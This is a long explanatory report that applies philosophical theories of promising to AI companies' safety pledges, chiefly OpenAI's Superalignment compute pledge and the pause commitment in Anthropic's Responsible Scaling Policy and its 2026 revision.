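# Theories of promising and the safety pledges of AI companies

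## What a promise is and what AI companies have pledged

To promise is to take on an obligation to someone else by giving one's word. Philosophers have argued for centuries about why giving one's word should create an obligation. In the 2020s, this question became relevant to companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which have told governments, funders and the public what they will do to keep their systems safe. For example, they have said they will test a model before releasing it, or stop training if safeguards fall behind. Some later rewrote these commitments or did less than they had announced. Critics accuse them of breaking promises. Defenders answer that the texts allowed for revision, or that a developer who holds back alone achieves little.

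Who is right depends partly on what the companies wrote and did, and partly on what a promise is. In this report, a *pledge* is a company's public or private statement that it will or will not do something for the sake of safety. Calling a statement a pledge leaves open whether the company promised anything.

### A lift to the airport

Tom asks his colleague Nora to drive him to the airport on Friday at six. She says she will, so he does not book a taxi. Nora, the promisor, now has a duty that she owes to Tom, the promisee, in particular. Philosophers call this a directed duty. If Nora stays at home on Friday, a neighbour may think less of her, but Tom is the one she has wronged, and he is the one who can demand an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), promissory duties differ from a duty such as not harming people in that the promisor owes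 them only to the promisee and nobody has to take them on.

Tom contributed to the promise too, by hearing the offer, accepting it and beginning to count on it. This is usually called uptake, a term the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson used. The philosopher Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which nobody can give to a person who refuses it. If Tom had replied that he preferred the train, Nora would only have tried to promise. Philosophers disagree about how much uptake a promise needs. Familiar hard cases include promises to the dying, to small children, and to people the promisor has not yet identified.

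Tom can also release Nora from her promise, for example by telling her that his sister will take him instead. This power belongs to the promisee, so Nora cannot free herself by deciding on Thursday night that she would rather stay in. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that a person bound only by a promise to himself has no real obligation, since he can release himself whenever he likes. The same worry applies to any pledge that its maker can rewrite.

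Nora may sometimes break her promise to Tom without asking him. If her daughter falls down the stairs at half past five, she should drive to the hospital. T. M. Scanlon, whose work on promising has shaped much of the recent debate, calls a reason strong enough to permit this a "special justification." Unlike a release from Tom, such a reason does not cancel the promise, so Nora still owes him a phone call and perhaps the taxi fare. A better invitation for Friday evening would not count as a special justification. One of the main disputes over AI pledges is whether a rival company's progress would count as one.

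Promises can have conditions. If Nora promises to drive Tom unless it snows, and it snows, she can stay home without breaking her promise. AI companies' pledges often contain a revision clause, which lets the company change the pledge, as if Nora had added that she might change the plan before the drive. Some contain a competitor clause, which loosens the pledge if rival developers do not do the same. Nora would be adding a similar condition if she promised to drive Tom only as long as his other friends took their turns.

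Nora could have talked about Friday without promising anything. She might have predicted that she would be passing the airport at about six. If she then takes another road, her prediction was wrong, but Tom has no complaint. She might have told him that she intended to drive that way, but people change their plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view of Joseph Raz and others that stating a mere intention cannot be the basis for the kind of expectation that goes with a promise. Or she might have a policy of driving colleagues to the airport whenever she is in town. A policy is a general rule for her own conduct, and she can drop it unless she has also promised someone to keep to it.

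Lying is a different wrong from breaking a promise. If Nora tells Tom about a plan she does not have, she wrongs him by deceiving him, even though she has promised nothing. If she makes a sincere promise on Monday and reneges on Friday, she has broken her word without lying. This matters for companies because evidence that executives meant what they wrote clears them of deceit, but not of breaking a promise.

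Nora can make a promise without using the word "promise". Roman law offered a formal ritual in which one party asked whether the other promised and the other replied that he did. Without such a ritual, people have to judge whether someone has promised from the words, the setting and what both sides understood, which is often hard with corporate prose. Oaths make this harder still, because a doctor who swears the Hippocratic oath surely takes on obligations, but it is not obvious to whom. Kyle Fruh argues that oaths create voluntary obligations with no counterparty. A company's solemn declaration to the world can look more like an oath than like Nora's offer to Tom.

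### Five accounts of why promises bind

David Hume called the way a form of words can create a duty "one of the most mysterious and incomprehensible operations that can possibly be imagined". Most later theorists of promising have tried to remove the mystery, and their theories differ on what the wrong would be if Nora did not come on Friday.

On the expectation account, which Scanlon developed, a promise binds because the promisor deliberately gave the promisee an assurance that the promisee wanted. Nora wrongs Tom by leading him to expect the lift, knowing that he wanted to be sure of it, and then letting him down, even if he still catches his flight. On the reliance account, which Thomson defended, Nora invited Tom to arrange his Friday around her, he did so, and the wrong lies in his resulting loss, such as the missed flight or the price of a last-minute taxi. On the practice account,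 John Rawls described promising as a practice with rules, much like a game, and a person who takes the benefits of a fair practice must do her part in it. By staying at home, Nora free-rides on the trust that other people have built up by keeping their promises. Defenders of the normative power account hold that people can create duties simply by declaring them, and that this power is valuable. David Owens, one of them, uses his own example of a promised lift, in which the promise gives the passenger authority over whether the driver drives. Nora therefore wrongs Tom by settling a question that had become his to settle. On Margaret Gilbert's joint commitment account, Nora and Tom made the promise together and neither is entitled to end it alone, so Nora wrongs Tom by ending it without him.

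The accounts give different answers if the story changes a little. Suppose Nora has let Tom down so often that he didn't believe her this time and quietly booked a taxi. He expected nothing and lost nothing when she stayed at home. Most people would feel that she had still wronged him, but the expectation and reliance accounts have trouble explaining why. The normative power account explains it easily, because Tom's authority over the drive never depended on his believing that she would come. People who hear a new pledge from a company with a poor record of keeping its word are in something like Tom's position.

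Not all philosophers divide theories of promising into five groups. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, separates those who trace the obligation to the rules of a social practice from those who see a broken promise as a direct wrong to the person whose expectations are disappointed. Liberman (2020) sorts the popular views into three groups: conventionalist (the practice account), expectationalist and normative power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds joint commitment and puts reliance under expectation. There is a case for keeping reliance and expectation separate. *The value of a promise* (1992) reports that the two theories have traditionally been treated as incommensurable rivals, and the difference between being disappointed and losing money is large when a pledge has thousands of readers and only a few of them have changed their plans because of it.

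Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace, replying to Scanlon, proposed a hybrid theory in which the social practice of promising explains why there is an obligation, and the promisee's expectations explain why breaking it wrongs him in particular. A company that breaks a pledge might likewise do wrong in more than one way, and to more than one party.

### How a company can promise

Nora can promise because she can form an intention, speak for herself and remember on Friday what she told Tom earlier in the week. A company has no single mind to do these things, so one might suspect that a corporate promise is really the promise of whichever executive was speaking, and that it goes with the executive when they leave. Philosophers and lawyers have long debated whether companies, churches and states are agents or collections of individuals that only look unified. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit argue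 that corporate agents exist over and above the people who compose them.

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) explains what people need to form a group agent. He asks the reader to imagine strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about them as a group settles what they would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A corporation, by contrast, has standing procedures for deciding what to do across a wide range of situations. Its members go along with those procedures knowingly, though not always willingly. Someone who takes a job because the alternative is destitution still plays a part in the firm's actions. The members also accept an authorised spokesperson, or construct a common voice by some agreed method, and this enables the group to make and honour commitments.

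Pettit adds that a corporation can keep revising its beliefs and aims as circumstances change, even as the people in it come and go. This is the most important part of the theory for safety pledges. When a chief executive announces a safety commitment on the company's behalf, the company itself has made a promise, and a new chief executive inherits it much as he inherits the firm's debts. New managers may still have a good argument for dropping the pledge, but their absence when it was made is a poor one.

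Not everything an officer says counts as a statement by the company. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, argue that a group acts through its members when they act within their roles and because of those roles. A policy that the board approved and the company published easily meets that condition, but an executive's remark over dinner may not. Interviews fall somewhere in between, since companies have their leaders give interviews in order to speak for the firm.

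Some people doubt that companies can have the full range of obligations that individuals have. Collins and Lawford-Smith discuss a version of this doubt in Peter Singer's remarks on art galleries. Singer argues that a gallery exists for a particular purpose, and that spending its funds on the global poor would betray its founding deeds and the donors who relied on them. An investor might similarly argue that a firm exists to earn a return and shouldn't restrict itself for the sake of public safety. But Singer's point concerns a general duty to help strangers, and a gallery's devotion to art doesn't excuse it from lending a painting it has promised to lend.

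Collins and Lawford-Smith answer the general doubt by examining what different kinds of obligation require of whoever bears them. Some require an agent with a stable identity over time, and promise-keeping looks like a clear instance, since whoever keeps a promise has to be the one who made it. They conclude that groups generally meet the requirements, and that where a group fails, individuals can fail in the same way. Large firms, with their lasting structure of offices and procedures, are among their standard examples. It is less clear what happens when that structure changes, for instance when a nonprofit laboratory reorganises around a commercial company. The promisor remains the same when the chief executive changes, but a change in the organisation's purpose might give its successors a better excuse for not keeping the promise, or might itself break the promise.

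### The forms that the pledges take

AI companies have made their safety pledges in four main forms. One is a text agreed with a government. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted a list of voluntary commitments announced by the White House, including internal and external security testing of their systems before release. This form comes closest to the promise of a lift, because an identifiable party asked for the commitment and accepted it. It remains an open question whether the government was itself the promisee or received the promise on behalf of its citizens.

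Other pledges are policies that a company writes and publishes by itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which first appeared in September 2023, contained an undertaking to pause the training of more powerful models if the company's safety measures had not kept pace, as well as a revision clause. Nobody outside the company had to agree to the text, so any uptake came from employees, customers, officials and others who read it and began to count on it. The title of such a document is weak evidence of whether it contains a promise, because a company can put a promise inside a document it calls a policy, just as Nora could tell Tom about her habit of driving colleagues and then add that he could depend on her this Friday.

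A pledge of resources is more exact. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Specifying a fraction and a period makes it easier to say what would count as keeping the pledge, but outsiders still cannot easily check whether it has been kept, since only the company knows how it divides its computing power.

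The last form is the spoken or private assurance. Some people who dealt with Anthropic in its early days, including at least one investor, reportedly came away with the understanding that the company did not intend to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. The first difficulty with such assurances is establishing what was said. The next is deciding, as in Nora's case, whether the speaker was making a promise or describing a plan, and a listener who badly wants an assurance may easily mistake a plan for a promise.

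Most of these pledges are not contracts. Courts in England and other common law countries have generally enforced a promise only if the promisor received "consideration", meaning something of value in exchange. Tom gave Nora nothing in exchange for his lift, so he would probably fail if he sued her, but that doesn't mean she did nothing wrong. People who read a company's published safety policy have usually given nothing in exchange for it either. Funders who gave money because of an assurance may have a stronger legal case, and legislators in California have begun to attach legal duties to the safety policies that developers publish. The other pledges seldom create a contract, so the first question about them is whether the company had a moral obligation to anyone to do what it announced.

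## OpenAI's pledge of computing power for alignment research

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new research team that was to find ways, within four years, of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, was to lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. "Compute" means computing power.

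OpenAI called its four-year goal incredibly ambitious and admitted that it might not succeed, so nobody could fairly take the goal for a promise. But the company controlled how it used its own chips, so it could promise computing power. The words "we are dedicating" could still describe a decision without promising to stick to it, much as Nora might tell Tom her plans for Friday. However, Leike soon told Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that OpenAI had made a commitment which nobody had forced on it, and that this showed how serious the company was. Having sought credit for binding itself, OpenAI would have trouble arguing later that it was only describing its plans.

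The announcement had no clause allowing OpenAI to revise the pledge. OpenAI wrote that it expected its research priorities to change a good deal, but that sentence was about which problems the researchers would study, not how much computing power they would get.

### Ten months of Superalignment

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other. The company told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

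A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported the accounts of half a dozen people familiar with the team in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said that OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter, and that the team's share never came close to 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but the leadership routinely turned this team down. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not comment. Most of the sources thought the shortage had grown worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the team had been short of computing power from its first days. The sources spoke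 anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but they agreed that the team never got its 20%, and Leike had complained of the shortage under his own name.

OpenAI's first replies defended its general approach to safety. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and argued for rigorous testing of the models under development. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they were willing to delay releases if safety required it, and OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across the company. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in moving the researchers into the wider research division, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Neither OpenAI's replies nor Holmes's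 article addressed the 20% pledge.

In a letter of 22 July 2024, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), five US senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He also maintained that the promise had always covered safety work throughout the company. The next day Altman wrote that at least a fifth of the computing power would go to "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024). OpenAI thus claimed to be keeping the pledge, and judging that claim requires knowing what it had pledged.

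### Twenty per cent of what?

Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power, where a unit is a fixed amount of chip time. Taken literally, the pledge is for 20 units, or 5 a year if the company spreads them evenly. Suppose the company's total also triples every year, from 100 units in the first year to 2,700 in the fourth. The 5 units are then 5% of the total in the first year, 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth. The table compares this reading with three others, using invented numbers and giving each percentage as a share of that year's total.

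| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) | Units in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 20% of each year's total | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

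The largest interpretation of the pledge would provide forty times as much computing power as the smallest. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 5% a year, 20% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end.

Many outsiders seem to have assumed the most generous reading. The South China Morning Post took the pledge to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, Wiblin described it to his listeners as over 20% of the company's computational resources, and the senators used a similar phrase. The words "to date" rule this reading out. Leike explained to Wiblin that the figure covered everything OpenAI had access to at the time and everything it had ordered, which raises the total above the 100 units but still fixes it as of July 2023. One of Wiblin's listeners had already noticed that the share would shrink as the company grew. Leike answered that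 the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, and that it was an increase of much more than three times. He had also written that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). That was true in 2023, but on the invented numbers the pledged amount would be a very small share of OpenAI's computing power by 2027.

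It is also unclear who was supposed to get the computing power. Kahn's sources speak of a commitment to the Superalignment team. OpenAI introduced the team and pledged the 20% "to this effort" in a single sentence near the top of its announcement, but further down it pledged the 20% to solving the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike gave Wiblin the same account, saying that his team might develop a method and another team might then use most of the computing power to scale it up. So the refusals Kahn reported do not by themselves show that OpenAI broke its pledge, since other groups may have been using computing power for the same purpose.

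The 2024 version is much broader. When OpenAI launched Superalignment, it said the team's work would add to its existing work on the safety of current models, including misuse and bias. If the company now counts that existing work towards the 20%, it is no more keeping its original pledge than Nora would keep her promise to Tom by driving another colleague to the airport.

### Breaking a promise before it falls due

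The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027, so on a literal reading OpenAI still has time to keep it. Critics who say OpenAI has already broken the promise need to explain how a promise can be broken before its deadline.

English judges considered a similar problem in *Hochster v De La Tour* (1853). A traveller had hired a courier for a journey starting in June, and in May he wrote that he no longer wanted him. The court allowed the courier to sue at once. The same holds for ordinary promises. If Nora tells Tom on Wednesday that she won't drive him on Friday, he can complain on Wednesday. He can also complain if she says nothing and boards a plane to Lisbon on Friday afternoon, because she has made the lift impossible.

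OpenAI did neither. In 2024 it repeated the commitment. The literal pledge becomes easier to keep as the company's computing power grows. In the fourth year of the example, the company could use all 20 units in less than three days.

The literal reading also looks inadequate because it ignores when the resources arrive. Leike told Wiblin that the researchers had chosen four years because they wanted a solution before anyone needed it. If Nora promises Tom ten hours of tutoring in the month before an exam and offers all ten on the last night, she has technically kept her promise, but she knows that he can't use them. Someone who pledges resources for a four-year research effort likewise implies that the researchers will get them while they are still useful.

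In OpenAI's favour, Leike also said that no existing method was ready to run at large scale, and that he expected to use a lot of computing power once AI systems could do alignment research themselves. An honest plan might therefore have started small, but it would have been easy to explain to the team and would not obviously have required the leadership to repeatedly refuse requests. Although nobody can show before July 2027 that OpenAI has broken the literal text of its pledge, Kahn's evidence suggests that by early 2024 it was not behaving like a promisor who meant to keep the pledge as naturally understood.

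Some of the harm may already have happened by then. A researcher who joined in 2023 because of the 20% pledge and spent ten months waiting for the computing power doesn't get those months back even if OpenAI spends 20 units in June 2027.

### Promises and reliance

On the reliance account, harm of this kind explains why promises bind at all. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick defended a version of it in a 1972 symposium with Joseph Raz. He argued that a person who deliberately leads others to rely on him must not then let them down to their cost. Someone who holds a ladder while a friend climbs it has this duty even without promising anything. A promisor invites reliance more openly, because she speaks in order to get the promisee to count on her. This would explain how words can create a duty, since breaking a promise is one way of harming people and everyone already has a duty not to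 do that.

Patrick Atiyah, a historian of English contract law, drew a more radical conclusion in *Promises, Morals, and Law* (1981). He thought the best reasons for holding someone to a promise were that somebody had already lost by relying on it, or that the promisor had already received something in return. If neither had happened, he thought the obligation to keep the promise was weak.

In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson argues that the claim arises earlier. People give their word when they assert something to another person and thereby invite her to rely on its being true, and she has a claim against them once she receives and accepts the invitation. On this view, Tom acquires his claim when he thanks Nora and says he will count on her, even if he has not yet decided against booking a taxi.

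OpenAI's announcement comes close to Thomson's description. Right after the sentence about the 20%, the company wrote that it was looking for excellent researchers and engineers, and it ended by urging people who had never worked on alignment to switch to it. Three weeks later, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike restated the pledge and said that the team was hiring a lot of people. Computing power limits the experiments a researcher can run, so a candidate comparing employers had good reason to care about it.

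If breaking a promise is wrong because of the promisee's loss, as the reliance account holds, then a promisor who makes up for the loss seems to have done nothing wrong, a consequence that troubles many philosophers. Suppose a researcher could have had 2 units of computing power at a university. She joins OpenAI because the pledge leads her to expect 4, and she gets 1. To put her where she would have been without the pledge, OpenAI has to give her 1 more unit. To put her where the pledge would have put her, it has to give her 3 more. Lon Fuller and William Perdue drew this distinction for contract law in 1936, and called the two amounts the reliance interest and the expectation interest. The reliance account most naturally supports the smaller amount, but most people think that a promisor owes the larger one or, better still, what was promised.

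### When nobody has relied

A son promises his dying mother that he will look after her garden. She dies an hour later, having changed no plans. Most people would say he still has some obligation, but the simplest version of the reliance account implies that he has none. The same is true of Nora's obligation to Tom in the version of the story where he doesn't believe her and quietly books a taxi.

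Defenders of the account have several answers. Thomson's version can explain the mother's case, since she accepted her son's invitation, but it has more difficulty with Tom's case, since he only appeared to accept Nora's invitation. Fuller and Perdue pointed out that people often rely on a promise by not doing something, such as not looking for another offer, and that the resulting losses are hard to prove. This is a good reason for a rule that protects promisees in general, including some who have lost nothing. Atiyah could accept the result and say that people overestimate how much they owe when nobody has relied on them.

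Atiyah's answer is hard to accept when applied to companies. It implies that the worse a company's record of keeping its pledges, the less wrong it does by breaking a new one, because fewer people will have believed the pledge and relied on it.

Critics also argue that the account is circular. Tom relies on Nora because he thinks she is bound to come, and if she is bound only because he relies on her, it is hard to see how the reliance or the obligation could begin. But Tom may have other reasons to rely on her. He may know that she likes him, or that she would be embarrassed to let him down after plainly saying she would come. People who read OpenAI's announcement had similar reasons to rely on its pledge. The company wanted to recruit researchers, and it had attached its chief scientist's name to a public number.

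OpenAI invited people to rely on the pledge, but it is harder to establish how much anyone did. According to AIwire, most of the previous alignment team moved to Superalignment, but they might have done so without the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of computing power had held up the team's more ambitious ideas. That is a loss compared with what OpenAI announced, but it is a reliance loss only if the researchers could have done better elsewhere. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left by August 2024. This suggests that many of them had lost confidence in the company, but it isn't evidence that they had joined because of the pledge.

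There is even less evidence that outsiders relied on the pledge. Wiblin told his listeners that OpenAI's effort to align superintelligence was probably the best-resourced anywhere. A donor who heard this might have given to another cause, and a young researcher might have picked a different problem, believing OpenAI would handle this one. But choices like these leave almost no record. The senators wrote because they had doubts and were checking whether OpenAI would keep its word, so they were not yet relying on the pledge.

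### Care and warning without a promise

Even someone who denies that OpenAI promised anything has to address two principles in Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), neither of which mentions promises. Under the principle of due care, people must take care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about what they will do, when they have good reason to think that relying on those expectations would cause others significant loss. Under the principle of loss prevention, people who have intentionally or negligently created such an expectation must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss.

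Suppose Nora has only mentioned that she usually drives past the airport on Fridays. On Thursday she learns that Tom took this as an offer and cancelled his taxi. She has promised nothing, but if her remark was careless, she ought to phone him. If she phones in time for him to book another taxi, she doesn't have to drive him. Under the principle, she can warn him, find him another lift or drive him herself. For full promises, Scanlon adds a stronger principle, Principle F, under which a warning is not enough.

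The principle of due care applies to the ambiguity of the 20%. Newspaper readers who misunderstood the figure lost nothing significant, so OpenAI owed them little under this principle. It owed more to the people it was trying to hire, who could have based a career decision on the figure. Leike's explanations to Wiblin count in the company's favour, because he corrected the most generous reading within weeks. He did not say how the company would spread the 20% over the four years, and according to Kahn's source the team never found out. Altman's post of August 2024 made matters worse by leaving out the words "secured to date", just after the senators' letter had shown how easily people misread the pledge.

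The principle of loss prevention applies to the refusals. When OpenAI's leaders decided to turn down the team's requests, they knew they had recruited its members with a promise of computing power, or at least something that sounded very like one. They could easily have told the team how much it would get and when, so that its members could plan smaller experiments, move to another team or leave. If OpenAI did mean to provide most of the computing power later, telling the team so would have satisfied the principle.

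### What OpenAI would owe

If the pledge was a promise and OpenAI can still keep it, its first obligation is to do so. It would have to devote at least the literal amount of computing power to superintelligence alignment by July 2027, in a form that researchers can use, without counting the safety work on current products that it described as separate in 2023. Because OpenAI says it is keeping its word, it should also be able to say how much computing power it has used, for what, and how it counts, so that people who have begun to doubt the company can check.

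If OpenAI has already broken its promise, it still has an obligation. W. D. Ross (1930) held that people who have done wrong have a further duty of reparation. The legal philosopher John Gardner (2011) explained this duty by arguing that the reasons for the original duty survive the breach and are reasons to do the next best thing. If Nora fails to get Tom to his Friday flight, she still has a reason to help him travel, so she should offer to drive him to Saturday's flight. For OpenAI, the next best thing would be to give the missing computing power to the researchers who now do this work, inside or outside the company.

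Delivering the computing power late may not be enough, however. In the example, 5 units are 5% of the company's total in the first year and 0.2% in the fourth, so OpenAI would give up far less by delivering them late. The units would also be less useful to the researchers, who would by then be studying much larger models. Just as a borrower who repays after years of high inflation owes more than the original sum, OpenAI would have to provide more than the shortfall to make fair amends.

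The researchers who have left would gain nothing from this. On the reliance account, any who turned down better positions because of the 20% pledge have a claim of their own. They could fairly ask for an honest explanation, and perhaps for access to computing power wherever they work now. Courts sometimes enforce a promise because someone relied on it, but a former employee would have to show what they gave up because of the pledge, which would be difficult on the available evidence.

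## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attached a revision clause to its pledge to pause, which OpenAI had not done with its pledge of computing power. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and removed the pledge. Whether it broke a promise depends largely on what it had led people to expect until then.

### The policy of September 2023

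Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and called it a public commitment. The policy dealt with catastrophic risks, meaning devastation directly caused by an AI model on the scale of thousands of deaths. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but added little to what people could find with a search engine. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

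Higher levels called for stricter precautions. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic was to make its systems secure enough that criminals or terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. It was to release such a model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. If its ability to build models outpaced its ability to take these precautions, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling", delay the release of new models, or both.

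Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. It would set the warning threshold at about one-sixth of the level it considered dangerous, so a model that narrowly avoided a warning could grow fourfold before its next test and still be below that level. If a test triggered a warning and the precautions were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, training would resume only with the precautions in place. Anthropic also pledged to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to have an officer report to the board every quarter on how it was carrying out the policy.

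Under the revision clause, the board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, and Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a new level or adjusting the tests. It mentioned only one case in which it might loosen the restrictions substantially, which was an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. Even then, it would act only in consultation with governments and would publish its reasons as far as it could.

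The first version had no competitor clause, though Anthropic discussed competitors in a footnote on classifying models. It would measure a model's danger against a world without other companies' language models, because otherwise each company could use the others' dangerous products to excuse its own, in a "race to the bottom". The footnote did not cover what Anthropic would do if its rivals refused to pause, but it shows that the company had thought about the problem and did not want to lower its standards to theirs.

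Anthropic also highlighted the pledge in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. The company called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the protocols it was "unilaterally adopting".

### How the pledge changed

The next versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024, 2025) kept the pledge. Both open with the same sentence, which describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* likewise says that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

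But the second version did include a competitor clause. If another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since its models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the US government to act. Someone who first read the policy in 2025 therefore received a weaker assurance than someone who read it in 2023.

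Other changes were smaller. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its own rules in a few ways, including finishing one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline and running others without some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the risk had been minimal, and extended the deadline to six months. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered some kinds of sophisticated insider. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it relaxed the requirement in the same month that the company put its ASL-3 protections into effect.

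Anthropic described Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework". People make promises voluntarily too, so the phrase doesn't settle whether the earlier policy contained a promise. The important change was that Anthropic no longer pledged to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding than its own plans, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company has adopted two new instruments for itself, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets out safety goals that the company describes as public and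 "not hard commitments". In the Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months, the company explains how dangerous it believes its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The policy also includes a few commitments that depend on what competitors do.

Some of the old precautions remain. Anthropic commits to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including automated filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons and controls against the theft of model weights. It still has an officer responsible for the policy and a way for staff to report breaches anonymously.

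The policy has changed four times since February, but none of the changes restored the unilateral pledge. According to Anthropic, version 3.1, in April, clarified one of the capability thresholds and confirmed that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit, which would have been true anyway. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports, and version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 followed in July.

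### Scanlon's test for a promise

Scanlon's Principle F gives a precise way of asking whether Anthropic had promised to pause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in full. Applied to Nora's promise to drive Tom to the airport, it has six conditions:

1. Nora voluntarily and intentionally leads Tom to expect that she will drive him, unless he agrees that she need not.
2. She knows that Tom wants this assurance.
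3. She acts in order to give it to him, and has good reason to believe that she has succeeded.
4. Tom knows that she has these intentions and beliefs.
5. Nora intends him to know this, and knows that he does.
6. Tom knows that she has this knowledge and this intention.

If all six hold, Nora has to drive Tom unless he consents to her staying at home or she has a special justification.

The last three conditions require people to be open about their intentions. Suppose Nora leaves her diary where Tom will see the entry "airport, Friday, six", hoping he will count on her for a lift without her having to offer one. She has led him to expect the lift, but he doesn't know that she meant to, so she has manipulated him without making a promise. Scanlon thinks the duty to keep promises comes from a more general duty not to manipulate people unfairly, and the six conditions identify cases where one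 person has openly offered another something to count on.

Anthropic announced its change publicly and gave its reasons. Under Principle F, if the company had promised to pause, it needed the consent of the people it had promised or a special justification, even after giving this warning.

### What Anthropic assured people of

How the principle applies depends on what Anthropic led people to expect. It might have led them to expect that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind, or that it would follow whatever policy was in force and change that policy only by the published procedure.

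Scanlon's first condition seems to hold for Anthropic's pledge to pause. Anthropic acted voluntarily, wrote in 2023 that it wanted the policy to establish "clear expectations", and stated that it would pause and how it would pay for a pause. The second condition holds for some readers. The British government had called for policies of this kind, and many people who worry about AI wanted to know that at least one company would stop if it had to. An investor who hoped Anthropic would never stop did not want that assurance, so on Scanlon's account Anthropic did not promise that investor a pause.

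The third condition, which concerns Anthropic's aim, is more open to doubt. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its policy, says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted the policies to push companies to work harder on safety, to test rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. But he was not at Anthropic when it wrote the first version of its policy, so his aims are only indirect evidence of the company's.

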